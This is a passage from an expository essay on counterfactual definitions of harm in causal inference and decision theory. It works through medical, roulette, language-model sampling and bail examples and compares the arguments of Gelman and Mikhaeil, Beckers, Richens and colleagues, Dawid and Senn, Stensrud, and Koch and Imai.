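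Gelman and Mikhaeil explain the difference with two antidotes for a snakebite that is otherwise fatal. One fails in people with a certain genetic condition, who make up a sixth of the population, and the other fails in people with an unrelated genetic condition, who make up a seventh. So 5/6 × 1/7, or about 12% of people, would survive on the first and die on the second. If each antidote instead failed at random at the same rates, the calculation would still give 12%. A test could identify the 12% in the genetic case, but in the random case everyone has the same chances, so there is no such group to identify.

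If we could treat the same person many times under identical conditions, we could tell the two cases apart, because a genetic condition would give the same result every time. Real populations may contain both kinds of variation. In another of their examples, patients with migraine never respond to a headache treatment, while patients with other headaches respond with some probability.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a company that is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. The loss is determined, but they suggest that it could make sense to treat it as random, because those customers don't differ from the others in any way that matters. Whether to use fixed outcomes or chances therefore depends partly on what the analysis is for.

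Switching to chances doesn't free the hospital from its interval. Suppose that, given a patient's two chances, the results with and without the drug are separate random draws. The probability that the drug harms this patient is then p0(1 − p1). Averaging over all patients gives

H = s0(1 − s1) − Cov(p0, p1)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two chances rise and fall together across patients. The trial gives the first term, which is 0.1, but not the second. This is the correlation formula from the section on assumptions with chances in place of outcomes, and a deterministic world is the special case in which every chance is 0 or 1.

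If every patient has a 50% chance of recovery without the drug and an 80% chance with it, the covariance is zero and H is 0.1, even though the drug improves everyone's chances. Gelman and Mikhaeil use a game of Russian roulette to argue that a decision rule shouldn't count this as harm. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) argue in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that rules which do count it are coherent whether outcomes are fixed or random.

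### Computing harm from a complete list of causes

Beckers, who co-wrote the account of harm through actual causation, proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we shouldn't assume the world is deterministic, and with Pearl that we can still give counterfactuals a precise meaning. He requires every variable in a causal model to stand for a real property whose meaning we understand and which can vary separately from the others. The model must also be causally complete, meaning that once we know the values of its variables, no other cause makes a difference to the outcome. A model that meets both conditions may still contain chance.

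Given the variables in such a model, Beckers treats Y0 and Y1 as independent. The reasoning is that any lasting trait that helped patients both with and without the drug would be a cause of recovery, so a complete model would already include it. Only chance is left, and how chance affected a patient on the drug is no evidence of how it would have affected that patient without the drug. Beckers adds that the outcome under an action nobody took is an artefact of the notation, and that assuming independence is a formal way to make it irrelevant.

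The same rule can be stated more simply: after seeing what happened, we give probability 1 to the actual result under the actual causes and leave the probabilities under all other causes unchanged. For the patient who died on the hospital's drug, the probability of death with the drug becomes 1, and his chance of recovery without it stays the same.

Suppose the drug is the only cause of recovery and everything else is pure chance. The earlier calculation for independent outcomes then applies, so H is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and PN is 0.5. This assumption replaces the intervals, 0 to 0.2 for H and 0 to 1 for PN, with single numbers.

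Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, reach the same result by another route. In the networks of their title, every variable has a table with its probabilities for each combination of its causes. Pearl already assumes that we could change the mechanism behind one variable without changing the others. Galhotra and Halpern interpret this as statistical independence, and they extend it to the rows of a single table. What happens to a patient in the row for the drug then tells us nothing about the row for no drug. They prove that every deterministic model that satisfies these conditions and reproduces the tables gives the same probability for any counterfactual. For PN the result is

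PN = Σ P(c | A = 1, Y = 0) × P(Y = 1 | A = 0, c)

where the sum runs over the possible values c of the other causes of the outcome. To use it, we ask which causes were present among the patients who died on the drug, and how often untreated patients with the same causes recovered. Both are ordinary frequencies, so we can estimate PN without an experiment if we can observe all the causes.

Beckers proves that his account and theirs give the same answers. He also notes that the independence assumption appears on both sides of the original dispute. Dawid suggested it in his 2000 paper for models that contain every relevant factor, and Robins and Greenland adopted it in a commentary defending counterfactuals against him. This agreement doesn't prove that the assumption is true. But a determinist can accept the assumption too. If Pearl is right that a truly complete model contains no chance, then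 Y0 and Y1 are constants once we know all the causes, and the rule gives his answer. So the rule requires a complete model, but it doesn't require us to settle whether determinism is true.

### When a cause is missing

Treatment 1 shows how the calculation fails. The table gives the values of H we get by assuming independence within groups of patients who share the causes in the model. The last row gives the true values.

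| Causes in the model besides the drug | H for treatment 1 | H for treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resistance and allergy | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0.1 |
| All three | 0 | 0.1 |

Leaving out robustness gives the wrong answer for treatment 1, because robust patients do better both with and without the treatment. We then assume that the two outcomes are independent for some patients who would have recovered either way, and we find harm that doesn't exist. Leaving out resistance causes no error, because resistance affects recovery only with the treatment. For treatment 2, robustness matters only without the treatment and the allergy matters only with it, so the answer is right even if we leave out both. In general, the error equals the covariance that the missing cause produces between the two recovery rates.

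A missing cause can also hide harm. Imagine a third drug and a gene that a fifth of patients carry. The gene protects them from the disease but makes the drug fatal to them. Of the other patients, 37.5% recover untreated and all recover on the drug. The recovery rates are again 50% without the drug and 80% with it, but every carrier who takes the drug dies because of it, so H is 0.2. If we leave out the gene and assume independence, we get 0.1, half the true rate. Assuming independence is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

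Beckers points out that we can always achieve completeness by adding a single variable that stands for all the missing causes. But if we can't measure that variable, we don't know the recovery rates for each of its values, so we can't do the calculation. Galhotra and Halpern accept that their assumption is not always appropriate, because a hidden factor may affect the outcome under several settings of its causes. They defend it for cases where we can observe all the causes and nothing else influences the outcome. Few diseases meet that standard, and the hospital could not detect a missing gene from the trial, since the third drug produces the same recovery rates as treatments 1 and 2.

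### Systems that people build

Beckers concedes that his method is useful only where we can establish completeness, and he says systems we have built ourselves are an important class of such cases. He credits Galhotra and Halpern with the same point, which applies to manufacturing processes and all computer programs, including AI systems. An engineer can read a program and list everything its output depends on, but a doctor cannot do this for a patient.

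*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) applies this to language models. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, and a sampling procedure picks one. If we treat the sampling as truly random, Beckers's rule makes counterfactuals about prompts easy to compute. To learn what the model might have answered to a different prompt, we run it on that prompt, and the answer it gave to the original prompt doesn't affect the result.

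Computers, however, usually produce their random numbers with a deterministic procedure. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and it is right 50% of the time with an old prompt and 80% of the time with a new one. If the sampling is truly random and the model answers wrongly with the new prompt, the probability that it would have been right with the old one is 0.5. Across many such questions, the new prompt turns a right answer into a wrong one 10% of the time.

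Now suppose that the program draws a number between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order, and picks the token that brings the total above the number. If the right token comes first, the program picks it whenever the number is below that token's probability. So if the new prompt gives a wrong answer, the number was at least 0.8. The old prompt would also have failed with that number, so the new prompt never does harm.

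| | Truly random sampling | Same number under both prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the old prompt would have been right, given a wrong answer with the new one | 0.5 | 0 |
| Share of questions that the new prompt turns from right to wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

So even if we know every line of the program, the answer depends on whether we count the random numbers among the causes. Beckers prefers to leave them out, because people usually regard them as a detail of the implementation and intend the sampling to be random. He adds that we can't follow the actual numbers in practice, because a language model keeps no record of the steps in its computation. An operator who controls the program could save the numbers and replay a run, although that raises other problems. Either way, we can check completeness only after we have decided which variables to include.

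The list of causes also covers only the program. Suppose a program recommends the hospital's drug, the doctor follows the recommendation and the patient dies. The hospital had recently changed the program's prompt, and running the program shows that with the earlier prompt it would have recommended no treatment in 70% of such cases. If the doctor would have followed that recommendation too, the probability that the patient would have lived under the earlier prompt is 0.7 × PN. The trial data are consistent with any PN from 0 to 1, so this probability could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Complete knowledge of the program gives us the 0.7, but PN depends on the patient's body. The code also doesn't show whether the doctor would have followed the other recommendation, which depends on the doctor's habits and the hospital's rules.

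## The dispute over counting harm person by person

Even if there is a fact about whether the patient who died on the hospital's drug would have lived without it, his doctor still has to decide how much such facts should matter when she chooses a treatment for the next patient. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores these facts will do needless harm. Their critics reply that an agent that gives them extra weight will let people die whom it could have saved.

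### Objectives that depend only on outcomes

Richens and colleagues use the same objective as for aripiprazole, V = U − λh, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 maximises expected utility. An agent with λ = 3 accepts an extra unit of harm only for at least four extra units of benefit.

Their main theorems don't depend on any particular λ. They call an action strictly harmful if some other available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If a hospital can choose between no treatment, treatment 1 and treatment 2, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 leaves just as many patients alive and kills nobody. An agent that maximises the expected value of V, with any λ above zero, never takes a strictly harmful action, because the other action always has a higher expected V.

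They contrast this with factual objectives, which score an action using only the action, the context and the actual outcome. Examples are expected utility and scores learned from human feedback. Richens and colleagues ask what such an objective does when the environment changes only in how outcomes arise. They assume outcome dependence, meaning that for any two of the actions in question, the best outcome under either is better than the worst outcome under the other. The condition holds for a patient who cares only about survival, but not for one who would rather die treated than live untreated.

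They then prove two results:

- If outcome dependence holds for the default and one other action, there is a change in the environment after which maximising the user's own expected utility can lead to a strictly harmful action.
- If it holds for the default and two other actions, the same is true of every factual objective.

The two treatments show how the second result works. Suppose human reviewers teach an agent that a death after treatment 2 is worse than a death after treatment 1, so it prescribes treatment 1. Then the environment changes and the treatments swap effects, so that treatment 1 kills allergic patients and treatment 2 merely fails in some patients. Both recovery rates are still 80%. The agent's score for each treatment depends only on these rates, so it keeps prescribing treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful. Retraining won't help, because the new data look exactly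 like the old data.

Richens and colleagues also show how risk aversion, a familiar safety measure, can go wrong. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An agent that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. A risk-averse agent, which subtracts a multiple of the variance, never makes the trade, however risk-averse it is. It shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because it treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them. A sufficiently harm-averse agent makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

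With these numbers, the agent gives up the twentyfold bet only when its harm aversion, λ, exceeds about 12. The example assumes that the market would have done the same whatever the assistant did, so anyone can work out what the untouched investment would have earned, whereas doctors can't work out how a treated patient would have fared without the drug.

### What the theorems take for granted

The harm-averse agent can handle the change in the two treatments only if it knows about the change. For each treatment, the trial data are consistent with any harm rate from 0 to 0.2. An agent trying to maximise V with only these data must still pick a treatment, and choosing either drug is strictly harmful in one of the two environments. An agent relying on a causal model learned before the change would also go wrong, because it would still choose treatment 1.

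Richens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can evaluate V without a causal model. They assume that the agent has the correct model, and point to upper bounds on harm for when it doesn't. Their theorems therefore give a good reason to want causal knowledge, but they don't show that changing the objective would make an agent safer if it lacks that knowledge.

The first result also applies only to ties, because an action that maximises expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. When the only alternative is the default, the agent can avoid this harm by choosing the default in a tie, which requires no counterfactuals. A tie between two drugs, like the one between treatments 1 and 2, is harder to break.

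The second result seems to need an exception. The default has zero harm compared with itself, so an objective that always favours the default can never be strictly harmful. A hospital that never treats anybody, for example, would pass the test. For objectives that fail it, the theorem shows only that a bad environment exists, not how likely it is or how much harm the agent would do there.

### The case for expected outcomes

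Dawid and Senn call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They would treat a patient whenever similar patients recover more often with the treatment than without it. If 49% recover with it and 21% without it, the doctor should treat them all, and no other rule based on the same information will lead to more recoveries. Scarce doses should go first to the patients for whom the average effect is largest. So whenever a harm-averse rule changes the decision, fewer patients can be expected to recover, and Dawid and Senn find it hard to see this as ethical.

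Treatment 2 shows how counting harm person by person can lead to more deaths. If treatment 1 isn't available, V averages 0.8 − 0.1λ with treatment 2 and 0.5 without it, so an agent with λ above 3 withholds the drug. Of every 100 patients, this spares 10 whom the drug would have killed and loses 40 whom it would have saved. In Mueller, Li and Pearl's vaccine example, giving priority to younger people because the vaccine might save more of them would lead to about 10 more deaths for every 100 doses, since the average effect is 20 percentage points in the older group and 10 in the younger.

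Dawid and Senn add that a doctor gains nothing by guessing at a patient's unseen pair of outcomes. Suppose she assigns a probability to each of the four response types and averages the drug's effect over them. She gets B − H, the average effect she already knew from the trial. Their argument is correct if a life saved and a life lost count equally, but it doesn't address the view that they shouldn't.

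Preferring treatment 1 to treatment 2 doesn't lead to more deaths, so Dawid and Senn's objection doesn't apply here. A doctor could follow their rule and use harm only to break ties, which is enough to avoid strictly harmful actions. The two sides conflict only when avoiding harm means fewer recoveries.

### Harm without pairing outcomes

Stensrud has written critiques with two different co-authors. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, offer a definition of harm that a trial can settle. A treatment does interventionist harm to a patient if

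E(U | treated, l) < E(U | untreated, l)

where l stands for the patient's relevant features. These are the characteristics that doctors have measured before treatment and for which they know whether the treatment helps or hurts on average.

Under this definition, the hospital's conclusion about harm depends on what it has measured. The table shows the recovery rates with and without treatment, and whether the treatment does interventionist harm.

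| What the hospital knows about the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% against 50%: no | 80% against 50%: no |
| Robust | 100% against 100%: no | 80% against 100%: yes |
| Not robust | 60% against 0%: no | 80% against 0%: no |
| Allergic to treatment 2 | 80% against 50%: no | 0% against 50%: yes |

The definition therefore distinguishes the two treatments only once the hospital has a useful test. A robust patient who takes treatment 2 suffers interventionist harm if the hospital has tested for robustness, and none if it hasn't. This is awkward as an account of what happens to the patient, who is no better off when the doctor doesn't know, but it makes more sense as a guide to decisions, because a doctor can act only on what she knows.

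Sarvet and Stensrud also argue that interventionist harm is closer to what medical ethics means by "do no harm". Doctors can't avoid every bad result, so ethicists ask whether they have met a standard of due care. Several treatments may meet that standard if trials find them equally good. Treatments 1 and 2 have the same recovery rate, but in the model behind the example, each harms 16% of patients compared with the other, since 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% would live on treatment 1 and die on treatment 2, and another 16% would do the reverse. If both were accepted standards, a doctor who gave either would have acted properly. This is a fair point about what the profession asks of doctors, though a patient might still want to know which drug is more likely to kill people who would have lived without any treatment.

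They also question the extra weight on harm. Withholding the drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would save. Valuing the first more means counting errors of commission more heavily than errors of omission. The Hippocratic maxim may support this weighting without proving it correct.

Counterfactual and interventionist analyses find proof of harm in the same cases, and Sarvet and Stensrud conclude that counterfactual logic is unnecessary for detecting harm. Their conclusion doesn't settle how cautious to be when harm is possible but unproven. The trial of the hospital's drug doesn't prove harm under either definition, but a harm-averse doctor would still worry that H could be 0.2.

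### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil test the idea of giving harm extra weight with a game in which the right answer seems obvious. You must play Russian roulette with one of two guns. The status quo gun kills you with probability 1/6, and you may switch to one that kills you with probability 1/7. The spins are independent.

| | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| You live with either gun | 30/42 | 0 |
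| You die with either gun | 1/42 | 0 |
| Switching saves you | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| Switching kills you | 5/42 | −1 |

A life saved here counts half as much as a life lost. The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so under the rule you would keep the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil say that this makes no sense, and it is hard to disagree. Even a less extreme weight can give this result, because switching to the safer gun has a negative expected value whenever a life lost counts more than 1.2 times as much as a life saved.

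The result also depends on how the two spins are paired. If H is the probability that switching kills you, the probability that it saves you is H + 1/42. The value of switching is then 0.5(H + 1/42) − H = 1/84 − H/2, which is positive only if H is below 1/42. If the spins are independent, H is 5/42, but H could be anything from 0 to 1/7 without changing the risk of either gun.

Gelman and Mikhaeil trace the problem to a utility that depends on what didn't happen. They say such utilities, in general, violate the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. In their example, lottery A pays $100 with probability 0.6. Lottery B pays $100 with probability 0.5, and otherwise gives you a second lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.2. Both lotteries have a 60% chance of paying $100. But if $100 is worth 1 and any lottery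 loses a tenth of its value for being uncertain, A is worth 0.54 and B only 0.531, because the second lottery is discounted once on its own and again as part of B.

### The snakebite and the remedy

The two snakebite antidotes fail as often as the guns kill, but who dies depends on patients' genes. Switching would save 6/42 of patients and kill 5/42, so the rule again rejects the switch by 1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil find this verdict easier to defend than the one about the guns, even though it means that about 2% more of all patients die. Unlike in Russian roulette, the switch would kill particular people who would otherwise have lived. The trolley problem is similar, because you can save several people by causing the death of another.

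Their remedy is to replace fixed outcomes with chances and to apply the extra weight only when comparing those chances. In roulette, everyone's chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so switching is worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84. In the snakebite case, each person's chance of surviving with a given antidote is 0 or 1, so the calculation is the same as before and gives −1/21. The remedy changes only the order of the steps, averaging over the luck within each person first, then applying the weight, then averaging over people.

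Setting H to zero in 1/84 − H/2 also gives 1/84, so for roulette, the remedy amounts to deciding that switching harms nobody. This seems right for a gun with a random cylinder, but with a real drug, doctors would have to know whether a death reflects a lasting trait or bad luck.

### Three tuberculosis treatments

Sawant and Stensrud raise a different problem, which appears when there are more than two treatments. Their earlier tuberculosis example compared strong antibiotics with no treatment. They add weak antibiotics, which have no side effects but cure fewer people.

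| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant infection | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Multiple drug-resistant infection | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average rank | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

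If the ranks are the utilities, all three options have the same expected utility, and none does interventionist harm compared with another.

Now suppose the hospital switches to a new treatment whenever it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. The bounds are enough to decide each comparison, whatever the pairing of outcomes:

- Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients.
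- Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3.
- No treatment is better than weak antibiotics for between 2/3 and 5/6.

No patient has the same outcome under any two treatments, so every patient who doesn't benefit from a switch is made worse off by it. The hospital therefore moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment, even though each step looks like an improvement or at least a tie.

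Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to the rule, which counts people but ignores how much each one gains or loses. Expected utility can't produce a circle because it gives each treatment a single number. But that number depends heavily on the scale used to value outcomes. If the six outcomes are worth 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If they are worth 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order reverses. Sawant and Stensrud note that a suitable scale can produce any order of the three treatments, so the interventionist approach avoids the circle by making someone choose a scale.

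Giving extra weight to harm can stop the hospital from cycling through its options. If a loss counts more than twice as much as a gain, the hospital never moves from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong antibiotics to weak ones. If a loss counts more than five times as much, the hospital never switches.

The example is less damaging to Richens and colleagues, who account for the size of each loss and measure harm against a fixed default. Their V gives each treatment one number, so it can't rank the treatments in a circle. But all three treatments have the same expected utility, and any move away from the default harms someone. V is therefore highest for whichever treatment the hospital has chosen as its default, whether that is strong antibiotics, weak ones or none.

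### The axiomatic reply

Koch and colleagues reply that the critics apply the axioms to the wrong objects. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require preferences to be complete (you can compare any two options), transitive (they don't form cycles), continuous, and independent. Independence means that if you prefer P to Q, you should also prefer a lottery that gives P or R to one that gives Q or R with the same odds. If your preferences satisfy all four axioms, you act as if you were maximising expected utility.

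Preferences are usually defined over probability distributions of what actually happens. Koch and colleagues define them over joint distributions of the action and all the potential outcomes. The classical theorem carries over directly, so preferences over these joint distributions satisfy the four axioms exactly when some counterfactual utility represents them.

On this view, the tuberculosis circle is not inconsistent. Giving strong antibiotics to patients who would otherwise go untreated is a different option from giving them to patients who would otherwise take weak ones. The three comparisons therefore involve six different options, which can't form a circle. The circle appears when we ignore the alternative and compare treatments two at a time by their realised outcomes alone. Koch and colleagues show that such pairwise comparisons are guaranteed to avoid circles only if the utility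 in effect ignores how the outcomes are paired.

That may not reassure a hospital that has to pick one treatment. They suggest comparing all three at once, using a utility that depends on all three potential outcomes and gives each treatment a single score. They acknowledge that the ranking of two treatments can then depend on a third. Suppose the hospital scores each treatment by the chance that it gives a patient the best of the three outcomes, and that these outcomes are independent. The scores are 30/72 for strong antibiotics, 25/72 for no treatment and 17/72 for weak antibiotics. Strong antibiotics score higher than weak ones here, but weak ones score higher if the hospital removes the option of no treatment.

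They defend the roulette utility by applying it to bail decisions. A judge can release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may mean detention before trial. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would if the judge imposed bail. If each defendant's outcomes under release and under bail are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes one for about 12%. A judge who worries more about the harm the state does by coercion than about the crimes it prevents might reasonably choose release, using the same weights that look absurd in roulette.

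The example doesn't show that the judge needs counterfactuals, even though it makes the choice look sensible. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, not just those whom it leads to reoffend. A judge who gave that burden more than 1/42 of the weight of an avoided rearrest would also release the defendant. Koch and colleagues themselves mention a burden of this kind, to argue that ordinary utilities can also give silly advice in the wrong setting.

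They also use counterfactual utility to describe how people behave. In one experiment, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. A utility that includes regret about the option not taken can explain both choices, while one that depends only on the money received cannot. This is evidence that people care about what might have been, but it doesn't show that they should.

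Koch and colleagues also criticise Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy. The roulette weights are defined for outcomes of 0 and 1, and there are many ways to extend them to probabilities. One extension gives the answer that Gelman and Mikhaeil want, but another, which multiplies the probabilities, agrees with it on every outcome of 0 or 1 and still gives −1/21. Koch and colleagues also prove that, for two options and under mild conditions, any extended utility leads to the same choice as one without the asymmetry. This second criticism seems stronger for roulette, where everyone has the same chances, than for the snakebite, because Gelman and Mikhaeil average only over luck within a person and keep the asymmetry between people.

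### Coherence and ethics

The reply answers the charge that caring about counterfactual harm is irrational in itself, but it is a much weaker argument for doing so. The theorem accepts any utility over potential outcomes, including one with a negative λ, which would favour treatments because they kill people who would have lived. A coherent choice can still be terrible, as it is for someone who keeps the more dangerous gun.

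Koch and colleagues also identify the one further axiom that separates the two camps. It requires indifference between two situations if the action, the patients' characteristics and the distribution of actual outcomes are the same in both. Suppose the hospital's drug works like treatment 1 in one world and like treatment 2 in another, and 80% of patients given it recover in both. Anyone who accepts the axiom must regard the two worlds as equally good, even though a tenth of patients in the second die who would have lived without the drug.

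Mathematics can't settle the dispute. Koch and colleagues say that decision-makers should settle it according to their ethical or legal commitments, and that statisticians should find the best decision for whatever utility they are given. The hospital's statisticians may be unable to do that, because the hospital can't tell from its trial which of the two worlds it is in, and the expected value of a counterfactual utility generally depends on the answer. The exception is a utility that is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome.

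## Which penalties on harm can be computed from data

An agent can weigh counterfactual outcomes without knowing how they pair up within people, but only if its utility is built in a particular way. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, work out exactly which way. They use losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, so a lower number is better. The loss from a decision d can depend on both of a patient's potential outcomes, and its average over patients is the risk of that decision. With two options, a loss is additive if we can write it as

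ℓ(d; Y0, Y1) = c(Y0, Y1) + w0(d, Y0) + w1(d, Y1)

Each w term depends on the decision and on one potential outcome. The intercept c can depend on the pairing in any way, but it must be the same for every decision.

Koch and Imai assume that there is no confounding among patients with the same recorded characteristics, and that every option has some chance of being chosen. A randomised trial guarantees both. They prove that the data then determine the difference in risk between any two policies in every population if and only if the loss is additive. In special populations, the data also determine this difference for some other losses. One example is a population where everybody would die without treatment, so H must be zero.

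### The proof for two options and two outcomes

If the loss is additive, we can compute the risk of treating everybody minus the risk of treating nobody from s0 and s1. The average of c appears in both risks and cancels, and each remaining average involves only one potential outcome.

For the other direction, let Δ(y0, y1) be the loss from treating a patient with those two outcomes minus the loss from not treating that patient. The difference in risk is the average of Δ over the four response types. Writing their shares in terms of H, as before, gives

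s0 Δ(1,1) + (s1 − s0) Δ(0,1) + (1 − s1) Δ(0,0) + H × [Δ(1,0) + Δ(0,1) − Δ(1,1) − Δ(0,0)]

A trial gives s0 and s1 but leaves H free to move within its interval. The difference in risk therefore stays put only if the bracket is zero. In that case

Δ(y0, y1) = Δ(0,0) + y0 [Δ(1,0) − Δ(0,0)] + y1 [Δ(0,1) − Δ(0,0)]

which is a term in y0 plus a term in y1. Now use the loss from not treating as the intercept and put these terms into the weights for treating. The loss has the additive form, which completes the proof. With more options and outcomes, Koch and Imai make the same argument in linear algebra: any reshuffling of response types that preserves the outcome rates under every option has to preserve the differences in risk, and only additive losses meet that condition.

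An engineer can also use the bracket to test a proposed loss without any data, by listing its eight values (two decisions for each of four response types) and checking one equation. For larger problems, Koch and Imai set up a system of linear equations that has a solution exactly when the loss is additive. The number of values grows from 24 with three options to 10,240 with ten.

### Why the harm penalty fails the test

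If survival is the only thing that matters, the objective V = U − λh from Richens and colleagues corresponds to a loss of −Y0 without the drug and −Y1 + λ Y0(1 − Y1) with it.

| Response type | Loss untreated | Loss treated | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Recovers only if treated | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Recovers only if untreated | −1 | λ | 1 + λ |
| Recovers neither way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

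The bracket is (1 + λ) − 1 = λ, so the loss is additive only if the agent gives harm no extra weight (λ = 0). Otherwise the loss includes the product Y0(1 − Y1), which equals Y0 − Y0Y1. The average of Y0 is s0, but the average of Y0Y1 is the share of patients who would recover either way, which can't be learned from a trial. For the hospital's drug, the difference in risk is −0.3 + λH. At λ = 3, this could be anything from −0.3 to +0.3. The agent should give the drug if H is below 0.1 and withhold it if H is above that.

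Suppose we also penalize the agent by λ whenever it leaves untreated a patient whom the drug would have saved. Then Δ for that patient becomes −(1 + λ), the bracket is zero, and the difference in risk is −0.3(1 + λ) whichever drug it is. We can now compute the penalty's effect on this difference, but the penalty no longer changes the decision, because the agent gives the drug at every λ. The penalty was meant to treat killing as worse than failing to save, and we can't evaluate that asymmetry from the data.

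### Two options: nothing an ordinary loss couldn't do

Koch and Imai show that when there are two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss, meaning one that depends only on the decision and the outcome that actually followed.

Suppose the hospital assigns a loss of 1 to each death and adds a penalty r whenever it treats somebody who would have recovered anyway. This penalty refers to a counterfactual, but it is additive because it involves only Y0. The loss is 1 − Y1 + rY0 with treatment and 1 − Y0 without. Subtracting rY0 from both leaves their difference unchanged and gives 1 − Y1 with treatment and 1 − (1 + r)Y0 without. Penalizing needless treatment is therefore equivalent to rewarding recovery without treatment. The hospital gives the drug if 0.8 > 0.5(1 + r), that is, if r < 0.6. The answer is the same for treatment 1 and treatment 2.

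In Koch and Imai's example, a treatment saves 45% of patients, kills 30% and adds 0.1 to the loss. Under an ordinary loss, the treatment is recommended if a death adds at least 0.67 more to the loss than a survival. They then include regret, which adds 0.5 if the patient would have survived under the other option and 0.25 if not. The threshold falls to 0.42, as it would if the hospital had valued each life 0.25 more to begin with.

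The equivalence covers choices within one population. An official who can fund a programme in only one of two cities might care what would have happened to the people in each. Koch and colleagues show that an additive utility can then express preferences that no ordinary utility can.

### Release, supervision or detention

A third option makes additive losses more useful. Koch and Imai imagine a judge who can release a defendant, release them under supervision such as electronic monitoring, or detain them until trial. Let Y0, Y1 and Y2 be 1 if the defendant would commit no crime under release, supervision and detention respectively. Detention prevents all crime in the example, so Y2 is always 1. A crime adds 1 to the loss, supervision adds 0.03 and detention adds 0.3.

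The judge might want to count two kinds of harm:

- Harm to the defendant. The judge pays r for detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released, and r again if they would have done so under supervision. Needless supervision costs r/10.
- Harm to the public. The judge pays p for a crime under release that supervision would have prevented, or for a crime under supervision that release would have avoided.

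The penalty for harm to the defendant is a sum of terms that each involve only one potential outcome, so we can compute it from data. The penalty for harm to the public multiplies two potential outcomes together, like the harm penalty in the hospital.

In the example, 20% of defendants never offend, 25% offend only if released, 20% offend only under supervision, and 35% offend unless detained. So 40% would not offend if released and 45% would not offend if supervised, and a trial could show only these two percentages. The table gives the risk of each option, calculated from these numbers with r = 0.4 and p = 0.5.

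| What the loss includes | Release | Supervision | Detention | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and cost only | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.300 | Detention |
| Also harm to the defendant | 0.600 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervision |
| Also harm to the public | 0.725 | 0.696 | 0.640 | Detention |
| The same, if nobody offends only under supervision | 0.625 | 0.596 | 0.640 | Supervision |

The last two rows have the same loss and outcome rates, and differ only in how each defendant's outcomes under the three options are paired. The judge should detain if 20% of defendants offend only under supervision, and supervise if none do. The judge cannot learn which row applies from any trial of the three options.

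The second row does not have this problem, and no ordinary loss can reproduce its recommendations in general. Suppose that only 20% of defendants, instead of 40%, would stay out of trouble if released, and that nothing else changes. Needless detention becomes rarer, so detention's risk falls to 0.56, which is now below supervision's 0.588. An ordinary loss would still rank the two options as before, because it compares them using only what happens under each, and that has not changed.

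This works because the penalty for a missed alternative depends on the judge's decision. If the penalty for each missed alternative did not depend on the decision, the loss would again be equivalent to an ordinary one.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, apply additive utilities to real bail decisions in four Utah counties, with four options: release, low bail, high bail and remand in custody. Their trial randomised whether the judge saw a risk score, not the judge's decision, so they have to assume that no unobserved factor influenced both the decision and the chance of rearrest. This assumption is more believable here than in most courts, because Utah judges decided from paper files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the files. It could still fail if a judge remembered a defendant from an earlier case. In 52.7% of the cases where the judge did not see a score,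 the judge imposed cash bail although the algorithm would have recommended release, so the loss's treatment of needless detention matters a good deal.

A third option still does not help the hospital choose between treatment 1 and treatment 2. The recovery rates are 50%, 80% and 80%, and under an additive loss the risk of each option depends only on these rates. The two treatments therefore have equal risk unless the loss is defined to favour one of them.

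### What monotonicity buys

Koch and Imai also prove that, with two outcomes, every loss becomes additive if people's outcomes never get worse as the agent moves along an ordered list of options. With two options, this assumption means that the harmed group is empty. The other three groups then have shares s0, s1 − s0 and 1 − s1, so we can use these shares to compute the average of any loss.

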